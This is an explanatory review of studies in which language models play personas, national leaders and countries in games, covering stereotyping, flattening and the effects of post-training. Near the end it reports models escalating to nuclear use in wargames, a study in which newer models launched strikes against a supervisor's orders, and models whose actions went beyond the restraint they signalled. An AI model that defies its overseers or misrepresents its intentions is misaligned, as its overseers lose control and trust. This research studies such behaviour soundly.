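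In PERIL, a model set priorities before a game, such as how strongly to favour attacking the player with the most territory. A program, rather than the model, then picked individual moves at random, weighted by those priorities. The researchers compared two ways of turning a persona into priorities. In the direct method, the model read the persona and gave each priority a number from 0 to 100. In the other, the model answered a questionnaire in character, rating the truth of statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions," and a fixed formula converted the answers into priorities.

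Success in the game was much more closely related to a persona's strategic ability with the questionnaire than with the direct method. GPT-4o-mini had rated beforehand how strategic a thinker each persona described. When GPT-4o filled in the questionnaire, the correlation between that rating and success was 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in another, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With the direct method, it was 0.08 and 0.05. In the first questionnaire tournament, the CIA officer came fourth and the laughing child came last, although a person afraid of throwing things away came fifth.

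A description of character had little sensible effect on GPT-4o's priorities until the questionnaire broke it down into specific preferences. That fits the idea that goals matter more than character. But the questionnaire's designers decided which answers raised which priorities, so some of the strategists' success may reflect the designers' idea of good strategy. Some players in the direct method were also consistently stronger than others, for reasons that had little to do with the traits in their descriptions. Their rankings in the method's two tournaments had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire players.

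### When a role competes with payoffs

A persona can also matter without stating an explicit goal, because the model knows how people in that role usually behave. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, examined what happens when that expected behaviour conflicts with the rewards in a game. Four players each have two options:

- the industrialist can pollute or invest in clean production;
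- the government can leave the rules alone or regulate;
- the activist can save resources or campaign;
- the citizen can buy cheap products or support green ones.

These choices can combine in 16 ways. For each combination, a scenario gives every player a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that player. The paper calls the result a Green Transition if all four choose the green option, and a Tragedy of the Commons if all four choose the other. The second name is the usual term for a situation in which people ruin something they share by pursuing their own interests.

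Manoranjan and Gaikwad judge the outcomes by whether they are Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice. Formally, a combination $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every option $a_i$ open to that player,

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-i}^*$ stands for what everyone else has chosen. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be bad for everyone.

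One scenario is a debt crisis. These are some of the industrialist's payoffs:

| What the other three choose | Industrialist pollutes | Industrialist invests in clean production |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate, campaign, support green products | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| No regulation, no campaign, buy cheap | 15.0 | −0.5 |

If all four players choose the green option, the industrialist gets 3.0 but could get 9.5 by polluting. Because at least one player has a reason to switch, the Green Transition is not an equilibrium. If all four choose the other option, the industrialist gets 15.0 and would get −0.5 by investing in clean production, so it has no reason to switch. The researchers constructed the scenario so that the other three players have no reason to switch either, which makes the Tragedy an equilibrium.

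Twelve of the 53 scenarios are economic emergencies of this kind, where the Tragedy is an equilibrium and the Green Transition is not. The reverse is true in the other 41, which include a carbon tax of $200 a ton.

In the experiment's four conditions, players either have a persona or don't, and either see the full table of payoffs or have to infer their incentives from a short story. The industrialist persona prefers profit and flexibility but worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation. The activist persona includes the warning that "silence risks losing momentum." Players without a persona are identified only by number in "a strategic game" and have to choose according to the payoffs.

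One model at a time played all four roles in separate prompts, with no discussion and no second round. The models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters, the numerical settings a model learns in training), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All are small by 2026 standards, and anyone can download them. Each scenario ran five times in each condition, for 60 runs in the economic scenarios and 205 in the green ones.

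In the economic scenarios, no model with personas and visible payoffs reached an equilibrium in any of its 60 runs. When the researchers removed the personas and left the payoffs visible, Qwen-32B reached one in 54 runs and Qwen-7B in 39. When they removed the personas but hid the payoffs, Qwen-32B never reached one and Qwen-7B did in 4 runs, so the Qwen models reached equilibrium regularly only without personas and with visible payoffs. Llama and Mistral never reached one under any condition.

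The likely reason is that the Tragedy happens only if every player goes along with it, which includes the activist not campaigning. Three of the four personas lean towards green action, and one player who sticks to its expected part is enough to prevent the Tragedy. Whether sticking to the part is a mistake depends on what the payoffs include. If they already cover everything the activist cares about, campaigning when it lowers the activist's payoff is an error. But real activists often campaign even when it leaves them worse off, and a simulation in which they never did would be a poor one. By contrast, a designer who wants to know how firms respond to a tax needs the industrialist to respond to money.

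### How green were the outcomes?

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that, with personas, over 99% of the equilibria the models reached were Green Transitions. Much of this apparent push towards environmentalism comes from how they counted. In their statistical appendix, they count any equilibrium in the 41 green scenarios as green, and models with personas reached almost no equilibria in the other 12 scenarios, so the figure could hardly have been much lower. For the Qwen models, it was also 99% without personas when the payoffs were hidden.

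The personas also did not turn economic emergencies into Green Transitions once the payoffs were visible. None of those runs ended with all four players choosing green. In each, some did and others did not.

The economic scenarios with hidden payoffs give better evidence that personas push players toward green. Across the four models, all four players chose green in 98 of 240 runs with personas and in 49 of 240 without. The count rose for every model. These outcomes weren't equilibria, so the 99% figure doesn't include them, but they show that the personas changed what the players chose.

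The counts of equilibria are safer to rely on than the outcome labels, though. The main text describes the equilibria that the Qwen models reached in the economic scenarios as Tragedies, but the appendix's outcome tables list no Tragedies in any condition. Those runs may have settled on some other stable combination, or the labels may be wrong.

### Why Qwen-32B fell to 16.6%

In the green scenarios, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in the following shares of runs:

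| | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|
| With personas | 89.3% | 74.6% |
| Without personas | 96.1% | 16.6% |

Showing payoffs to players without personas lowered one model's figure from 96.1% to 16.6%, a drop of almost 80 points. The paper describes this as a drop when personas are removed and payoffs made visible, but neither figure comes from runs with personas. With personas, showing payoffs lowered the figure by about 15 points. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly. Without personas, visible payoffs lowered Mistral's figure from 98.0% to 50.2% and Qwen-7B's from 95.6% to 52.7%, while Llama's fell by only a few points.

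This is odd, because the payoffs in these scenarios make the Green Transition stable, so players that read the table correctly had no reason to abandon green. Manoranjan and Gaikwad argue that the story and the roles had been steering everyone towards the same outcome, and that players without personas responded to the numbers instead. That explains why these players stopped coordinating on green, but not why they got the numbers wrong. The table has 16 rows with four payoffs in each, which the researchers concede may be more than the models can handle.

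The payoff table and the words "strategic game" may also have led Qwen-32B to pick the selfish-sounding option regardless of the payoffs. That would give the right answer in most economic scenarios and the wrong one in most green scenarios, which is roughly what happened. Replacing "pollute" and "clean" with neutral letters would help test this. If this explanation is right, removing the persona gave the model a different role, that of a selfish player in a game theory exercise, rather than revealing a rational player underneath.

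The condition without personas was not a neutral baseline, because its prompt instructed players to choose according to the payoffs. According to the paper's appendix, players with visible payoffs were also instructed to find a Nash equilibrium. The experiment therefore compares a role with an instruction, and much of the difference between the conditions may come from the instruction.

How the persona was worded also mattered. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions, including a bare job title, a crude stereotype and one that told players to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style. Although the game and payoffs stayed the same, the seven versions produced more than two different outcomes per scenario on average, and five in some scenarios.

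### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the dove and hawk test, the Stanford trait test or the four-player game on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The study measures how often the models cooperate when researchers change the format of the persona, the framing of the instructions or the record of earlier rounds. This helps answer whether presentation matters, a narrower question than whether a role can outweigh visible payoffs.

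Other recent work suggests that decisions also depend on the underlying model. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude escalated steadily but stopped short of total war, GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline, and Gemini swung between restraint and extreme aggression. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions and played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy's success depended partly on the model.

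*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tries to separate the model's influence from the role's. It puts eight models into six roles in a crisis over Greenland and uses their choices to estimate what each model seems to value in each role. Wherever the researchers compared them, these estimates had the same signs and ordering as the model's overall estimates. This suggests that a new role adjusted a model's preferences without overturning them. If this holds more widely, a simulation in which one model plays every party will make the parties more alike than their personas suggest.

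### Setting goals, triggering roles and adding style

The strongest evidence that a persona changes a model's decisions comes from personas that set a goal. The hawks in Snow Globe and the president's priorities in the Stanford work both set goals, and PERIL's questionnaire did something similar by turning a character into specific preferences.

Role labels can also change decisions by triggering the behaviour a model associates with the role. The four-player game is one example. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another, in which models given a set of foreign-policy scenarios acted most aggressively when they played the United States. The effect is hard to predict because the designer chooses the role's name but not what the model associates with it.

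Personas that describe temperament or background without a goal have the weakest record of changing a model's decisions. Licato and colleagues conclude that such personas may change the style of a model's text without much changing its decisions. In the water negotiation, the coalition's persona includes both a goal and a description of temperament. "You want outside testing and public results" is a goal and would probably affect how the coalition scores a clause. "You do not trust the company" is closer to temperament and may only sharpen the tone of the coalition's letters.

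Designers can make a persona more effective by writing goals into it, but then more of the result comes from the designer. The hawks in Snow Globe went to war because Hogan and Brennen had told them war was acceptable. A simulation like that can help explore what might follow if a leader held a certain goal, but it provides no evidence that the real leader holds it.

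## Why do personas come out shallow or stereotyped?

A persona can have a clear goal and still be a crude character. For example, the coalition in the water negotiation speaks for eleven campaign groups. When asked about the testing timetable, a model might have the coalition give a speech about corporate greed, in much the same words in every run. The speech would be a caricature because it exaggerates what people expect of campaigners. Giving much the same speech every time would also flatten the coalition, hiding the disagreements among its eleven groups. Most research on these faults is about simulated survey respondents described by race, gender, age, politics or country, so it applies to presidents and companies only with some adjustment.

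### Measuring the two faults

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define an answer as a caricature if a reader can recognise the persona from it (individuation) and it plays up the persona's typical traits at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). Individuation alone is not a problem, since a pacifist and a general should sound different on defence spending.

To measure caricature, they had GPT-4 write 100 answers for each pairing of a persona with a topic. They also collected two sets for comparison. In one, an unspecified "person" discussed the topic, and in the other, the persona wrote about nothing in particular. For individuation, they trained a classifier to tell the persona's answers from the unspecified person's. For exaggeration, they found the words that best separate the two comparison sets and used them to build a numerical scale running from the topic to the persona.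 The score is

$$E = \frac{s - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{persona}} - s_{\text{topic}}}$$

where $s$ is the average position of the answers under test, $s_{\text{topic}}$ that of the unspecified person's answers and $s_{\text{persona}}$ that of the persona writing about nothing in particular. A score of 0 means the answers read like anyone's thoughts on the topic. A score of 1 means they read like the persona talking about itself.

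The classifier beat chance for all fifteen personas. In an online-forum setting, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity while the unspecified person wrote about computers. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, since simulated women scored low even though they wrote about how pleased they were with a new vacuum cleaner. The scores are for the 2023 version of GPT-4, but the method works on any model.

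Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, measured flattening. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities and compared their free-text answers with those of four models from mid-2023, using 100 answers per group for each question. They counted unusual phrases, measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, and sorted the answers into five positions. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions. The comparison of positions is a little uneven, because participants classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models', but the other measures don't depend on that step.

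For newer models, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculated how much of the variation in survey answers a person's group explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}$$

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation among simulated Americans. That is an extreme case, and when the models gave single answers, the median gap was 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, and the larger ones stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

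Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, but their measure, $\eta^2$, can't separate the two faults. If a model gives every conservative the same answer, the variation within the group disappears and $\eta^2$ rises, even if the simulated conservatives and liberals are no further apart than real ones are. Their other results show that the models also inflated the gaps between groups two to four times. A simulated cabinet could have both problems, with its hawks too far from its doves and too similar to each other.

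### Writing about a group and writing by it

Wang and colleagues trace some of the stereotyping to the training text. Web pages seldom state their author's identity, and when a page does mention "a blind person", the writer is often someone who can see. A model prompted with an identity may therefore draw on what outsiders write about the group.

To test this, the researchers asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they didn't belong to, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. When GPT-4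 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned the difficulty of seeing pictures of crowds at the border.

The effect nearly vanished when the model judged whether a message was offensive, and for White people it was much weaker on political questions. The researchers didn't examine the training text. Their best support for the explanation comes from replacing the label with a name. Names often appear beside text their owners wrote, so a name should lead the model to draw more on writing by the group. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man", the answers often moved closer to those of real Black participants but still didn't match them. Names typical of White people helped less.

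### The assistant behind the character

In pre-training, a language model learns to continue text written by a huge number of authors. Post-training then turns it into a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. In this account, a user who talks to Anthropic's Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

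Under this theory, a model asked to play a foreign minister can still draw on the other characters it learned in pre-training, but the Assistant's preferences may affect the performance. One of their experiments suggests how. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads for a dice problem and tails for a script to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, the model before post-training gave the two sides roughly equal chances. The model is writing the user's words at this point, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect the result.

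A similar bias could lead a model to write milder lines for a hostile minister, although most negotiating positions are far less provocative than poisoning a city. Marks and colleagues didn't test political roles and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains.

There is a dispute about which stage of training causes flattening. Wang and colleagues blame the standard pre-training objective, because it rewards a model for producing the likelier text. But that objective scores probabilities rather than single guesses. Suppose 70% of a group support a treaty and 30% oppose it. If the model gives support a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

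$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A model that always predicts support pays a very large penalty. Pre-training therefore rewards the right spread of opinion, at least as far as the training text contains it. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had also been through some form of post-training, so their results can't show which stage did the damage.

*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, compared open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. The models had to write a human speaker's next message in conversations from five collections. Before post-training, their messages covered nearly the same range as people's, scoring 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure where 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. After post-training, the scores fell substantially.

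How much damage post-training did depended on the model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On Reddit conversations, Kang's figures work out to a perplexity of about 13 for Qwen3-14B before post-training and 86 after it. The perplexity of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model rose only from about 11 to 13. The evidence of harm is weaker for conversational moves, such as asking or informing. Post-training made Qwen2.5-14B's mix of moves more like people's.

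The most relevant example for negotiation is a travel-planning task in which the simulated user had private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When asked how they were, the human and the model without post-training both said they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately said it wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seats. Post-trained models playing the user expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people. Some of that gap may come from how the preferences were counted, because the annotating model could spot them more easily when they repeated the prompt's wording. Even so, a model that discloses private aims this readily would simulate a negotiating minister poorly.

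In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's influence on decisions in six 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They stopped forty stories partway through, gave the characters detailed personas with goals and relationships, and had a model play out the rest. At each important choice, they also recorded what the model did without the persona, when it had only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by force, threat or deception.

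The default choice, made without the persona, already fitted the persona 72% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The persona demonstrably changed the rating in only 7% to 18% of choices. Agreement is easier because the scale is coarse. More than half of the choices called for "press", a rating that can cover two quite different actions. When the persona and the default disagreed, the default was more often the milder of the two. When a persona called for crossing a line, GPT-5.5 crossed it 64% of the time and the other models 79% to 87%.

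The characters remembered who they were, with average scores of 87 to 96 out of 100 for their knowledge, relationships and traits in interviews during the stories. One character, Isolde, affirmed in every interview that her supremacy came before any moral restraint, but then backed away from a forceful act just as the model did without her persona. Across all the characters, interview scores were almost unrelated to how much the persona changed decisions. An organiser who interviews a simulated general will learn whether the model remembers the part, but very little about what the general will do.

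### What a short prompt leaves out

A one-line persona such as "You lead a campaign group" leaves the model to fill in the rest, and results from Chen and colleagues suggest that a few facts about a person determine little about their views. They gave models each respondent's age, sex, race, education, region and politics, and compared the models' predictions with a simple table of the most common answer among similar people. On American attitudes, the table was right 59% of the time and the best model matched it. On values across 63 countries, where the prompts also included the respondent's country, the table was right 39% of the time and the models 17% to 25% when they gave a single answer. Real people with the same details often disagree, and the models were no better than the table at predicting who would give which answer.

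Adding detail to a persona is more likely to change the fault than to remove it. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models simulate 300 respondents per country. They measured how far each country's simulated answers were from the average across countries, then divided that distance by the same figure for real people. They call a result below 100% flattening, here meaning a loss of differences between countries, and a result above 100% caricature.

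| Description of the respondent | Differences between countries, compared with real people |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184% to 501% |
| One-line persona expanded into a profile | 44% to 99% |
| Long profile built from a fixed list of attributes | 14% to 59% |

The percentages overstate the errors. When the researchers exaggerated real countries' deviations by half, the measure rose to between 231% and 254%, so it grows roughly with the square of the exaggeration. A score of 501% therefore means the countries were a little over twice as far from the average as they should be.

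The long profiles flattened the differences between countries partly because the researchers drew personality and lifestyle from the same list for every country, so simulated Germans and Indians got similar lives. Yet these profiles usually scored best on standard accuracy tests, which compare each country's simulated answers with its real people's. A designer who chose a persona format by average accuracy could therefore end up with the one that makes the parties most alike. The measure also ignores direction, so two countries could swap opinions without changing the score.

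Caricature also depends on the question. Cheng and colleagues found less of it when the topic was more specific, such as a particular health question rather than "health". A specific question gives the model something to write about besides the persona's identity. By the same reasoning, asking for the coalition's view of clause 4 should produce less caricature than asking for its view of AI, although none of these studies tested organisations.

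### The same model in every seat

The Greenland crisis games suggested that using the same model to play every party can make the parties too similar. If the model's default choice matches each persona's choice three times in four, opponents will often make similar moves for reasons unrelated to their interests. This may contribute to the "farcical harmony" that the Stanford researchers noticed in simulated team discussions.

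Zhang and colleagues replayed 40 stories with six models, using one model to play all the main characters in each replay. A character achieved a goal by the end of only 7 of the 240 replays, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but with all six models she neither accepts nor refuses. In the replays, characters kept their goals, accommodated one another and avoided anything irreversible.

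Fiction is a demanding standard here, because an author has to finish the plot while a real dispute can drag on for years. The experiment also never mixed models within a cast, so the standstills might come from each character's caution, in which case they would occur even if every character had a different model. In a treaty simulation, a stalemate or a mild compromise could be mistaken for a finding about the parties when it is a tendency of the model.

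### From demographic groups to leaders and organisations

Strictly speaking, flattening means losing the differences among the millions of people a demographic label covers, so it can't happen to a persona of a president, who is one person. The nearest equivalent is losing the differences between how the president behaves in the first year and the fifth, or at a rally and in a private meeting. Researchers also can't recruit a hundred real presidents for comparison, so they have to check the persona against what the president said and did.

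Missing detail is less of a problem when the person is famous. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) tested models on the votes of real politicians and found that extra information in the prompt can steer a model more effectively when its training text probably covers the person. The models still showed a centre-left bias, both in predicting votes and in keeping to a politician's position when the researchers altered the debate.

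A persona of a famous leader can also come out shallow because much of the text about the leader comes from journalists, rivals and satirists rather than from the leader. For a hostile foreign leader, English-language text is likely to be mostly by outsiders. Aides often write the leader's own speeches, which are meant for an audience, so the speeches are a poor guide to what the leader would accept in private.

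Little-known officials have almost no public record, so the model has to rely on little more than the job title, and the persona works much like a demographic label. A company's head of safety, for example, may have published a few technical papers, while outsiders have written a great deal about AI companies in general. The findings on survey respondents probably apply most directly to personas like these.

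Small advocacy groups have the same shortage of text, and people tend to know them for a single cause. Cheng and colleagues found that personas defined by political ideology were among the most exaggerated, which suggests that personas of groups defined by what they campaign for may be exaggerated too. Simulating an organisation can also cause flattening in the full sense, because a single persona represents members who disagree with each other.

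### Do the remedies work?

Turning up the randomness of a model's output does little to help. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1.0 to 1.4. At 1.4 the model wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Longer personas are not always more accurate. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that, in a study of design preferences, personas with demographics and personalities matched real people no better than featureless ones. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of digital twins, which are simulations of particular individuals. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was at most about 0.2.

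Kang reports better results with backstories, which are first-person life stories. A model without post-training writes them when given an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", and Kang matches them to the demographics of real respondents. On three Pew Research Center surveys, models given these backstories came closer to the public's spread of opinion than models given earlier kinds of persona. Models given longer, interview-style backstories also reproduced some of the ways Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other.

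The success may depend on using the stories with models that have no post-training, which Kang argues take up a narrative more readily than assistants do. That would help explain why long profiles failed elsewhere. But the interviews and the people in them are fictional. They can make a simulated electorate more varied, while an invented childhood for a real finance minister would only add false detail. Simulating a named person this way would require interviewing that person or people who know them.

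Models without post-training have the strongest measured advantage in range and naturalness, but they continue text instead of following instructions, so they are badly suited to drafting a treaty clause on request. They also have fewer safeguards, and organisers who use the leading commercial models can normally get only the post-trained version. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the range of its training text would include outsiders' views of a group wherever outsiders wrote most of the text about it.

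In Kang's compromise, Tandem, a model without post-training writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. This kept nearly all of the variety and brought the mix of conversational moves closer to people's. The difference was 0.088 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.119 to 0.195 for the larger single models. Kang tested Tandem only on everyday conversation, so its effect on bargaining is unknown.

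Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, such as transcripts of the person it will play. *Point of Order* (2025) applied it to speakers at school-board meetings and in court. Fine-tuning improved fidelity to the persona in every model family and generally reduced drift over long meetings. Crowdworkers who compared four-turn excerpts could seldom tell the simulated dialogue from the real transcript. This is good evidence that the speakers sounded right, but it doesn't show that a simulated board member would vote the way the real one would. The method needs plenty of transcripts, so it suits a prime minister much better than a new campaign group.

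Giving each party a different model is easy, but none of these studies measured whether it helps. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it would not fix excessive caution, since all six models drifted in the same direction from the original stories. It would add some variety, because the models differ in how readily they behave unethically, but that variety could mislead. If Qwen plays Russia and GPT plays Norway, Russia may look more ruthless partly because of the model playing it. Organisers can check for this by rerunning the game with the models swapped.

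## How do models behave as national leaders?

"Simulating a leader" can mean playing a whole country as if it had one mind, playing an invented leader, or playing a real person. Researchers can compare a simulation of a real president with the decisions that president later makes, but an invented president has no real decisions to compare.

A model that plays a country may have no character to portray. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) prompts one model to act as a think-tank analyst and pick three actions a round for each of five governments from a prepared list. Red and Blue, the nuclear-armed rivals in League and Dawson's crisis, were also countries. In Wolfe's Arctic wargame, the prompt for the Russian side named Vladimir Putin but described Russia's institutions rather than him, so the role falls between a country and a real person.

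### Countries named after colours

League and Dawson had expected their two countries to escalate, partly because of an earlier game. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes that game, which simulated eight countries named after colours, with goals and histories loosely based on real ones. A single model played all eight in each simulation. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training, all of which have long been superseded.

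Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing one day. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences. The prompt contained a warning that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. The researchers calculated an escalation score by weighting each action by its severity and adding up the results.

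All five models escalated to some degree, most of them even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

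No people played the eight-country game, so its scores can't show whether human leaders would have been more peaceful. The Stanford wargame about Taiwan, which human experts also played, is better suited to that question.

### President Alpha and Premier Beta

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the models play two leaders. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated, cautious and worried about looking weak after early setbacks abroad. Premier Beta is an unpredictable party boss of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures. Alpha's country has more nuclear warheads, and Beta's has the larger army. Payne based the countries on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962, and the leaders closely resemble John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev.

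The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The games used seven crisis scenarios, including a race for rare minerals, a test of an alliance and a feared first strike. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won.

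In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent and itself, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do (the signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (the action), so a leader could promise restraint and launch an attack. Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The program gave each action a value between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only the descriptions. In general, the side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side won the game by taking a five-point lead.

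Each model could see its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the opponent had made a nuclear move far beyond what it had signalled, a record of the betrayal stayed in the prompt for longer, fading by about 15% a turn. The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising that action by one to three steps. Only the side whose action was raised knew it was an accident.

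In the table, tactical weapons are for battlefield use, and strategic strikes target places such as capitals and cities. Wins exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that roughly matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
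| Games at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games at the level of a strategic threat or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games that reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

When little was at stake, 84% of Claude's low-level actions matched its signals. In the middle of the scale, where the nuclear options begin, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it.

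GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, its most escalatory action in a typical game was to move nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game. In one game, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then escalated the campaign to all-out nuclear war.

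Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

### What the nuclear figures count

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and strategic threats in 76%. The 95% may overstate how many games included a nuclear strike, because it covers every action at the level of tactical use or above, and two of the options above that level are threats against an opponent's cities. Payne's paper mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat when no nuclear weapons had been used in the crisis.

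Another widely repeated figure overstates how often nuclear attacks led opponents to de-escalate. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, and Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives the same figure for tactical use. In the underlying paper, 25% is the rate after any nuclear-level action, including an announcement. The rate after tactical use or higher-level actions is 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix.

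*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents also distorted the results. They happened 46 times and could only make an action more aggressive. In two of the three strategic nuclear wars, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident escalated it. Gemini deliberately chose the third. Payne reports this, but still cites GPT-5.2's willingness to go that far as evidence that Claude's restraint was learned. The post also notes that no model's actions reached the level of tactical nuclear use more than 11% of the time. This is compatible with 95% of games counting as nuclear, because a game counts if either side reaches that level once in perhaps twenty turns.

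The lack of concessions is hard to interpret because the rules made conceding a losing move. Territory went to the more aggressive side, and a game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but not in a settlement. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended with a deal in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. Payne's simulated leaders could propose a ceasefire, but they could not make a deal like that and have it count as success.

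Some scenarios also pushed players towards nuclear weapons. In the first-strike prompt, failing to act first meant "certain destruction" and success required decisive nuclear action. The regime-survival prompt mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered".

### Evidence about leaders or about models?

Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in nuclear strategy and wargaming, argue that games like Payne's provide data about language models but very little about human leaders. Their essay, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, appeared in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks. They see a wargame as a way to study how people think under pressure. In their view, its value lies largely in the players' professional experience, their arguments with teammates and their explanations afterwards, which a game without people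 can't provide however many times it is run.

Payne would accept part of this, since he presents the work as a study of "machine psychology". But he argues that models could become a powerful tool for exploring crises once researchers know where the models reason like people. His 21 games couldn't show this, because no people played them.

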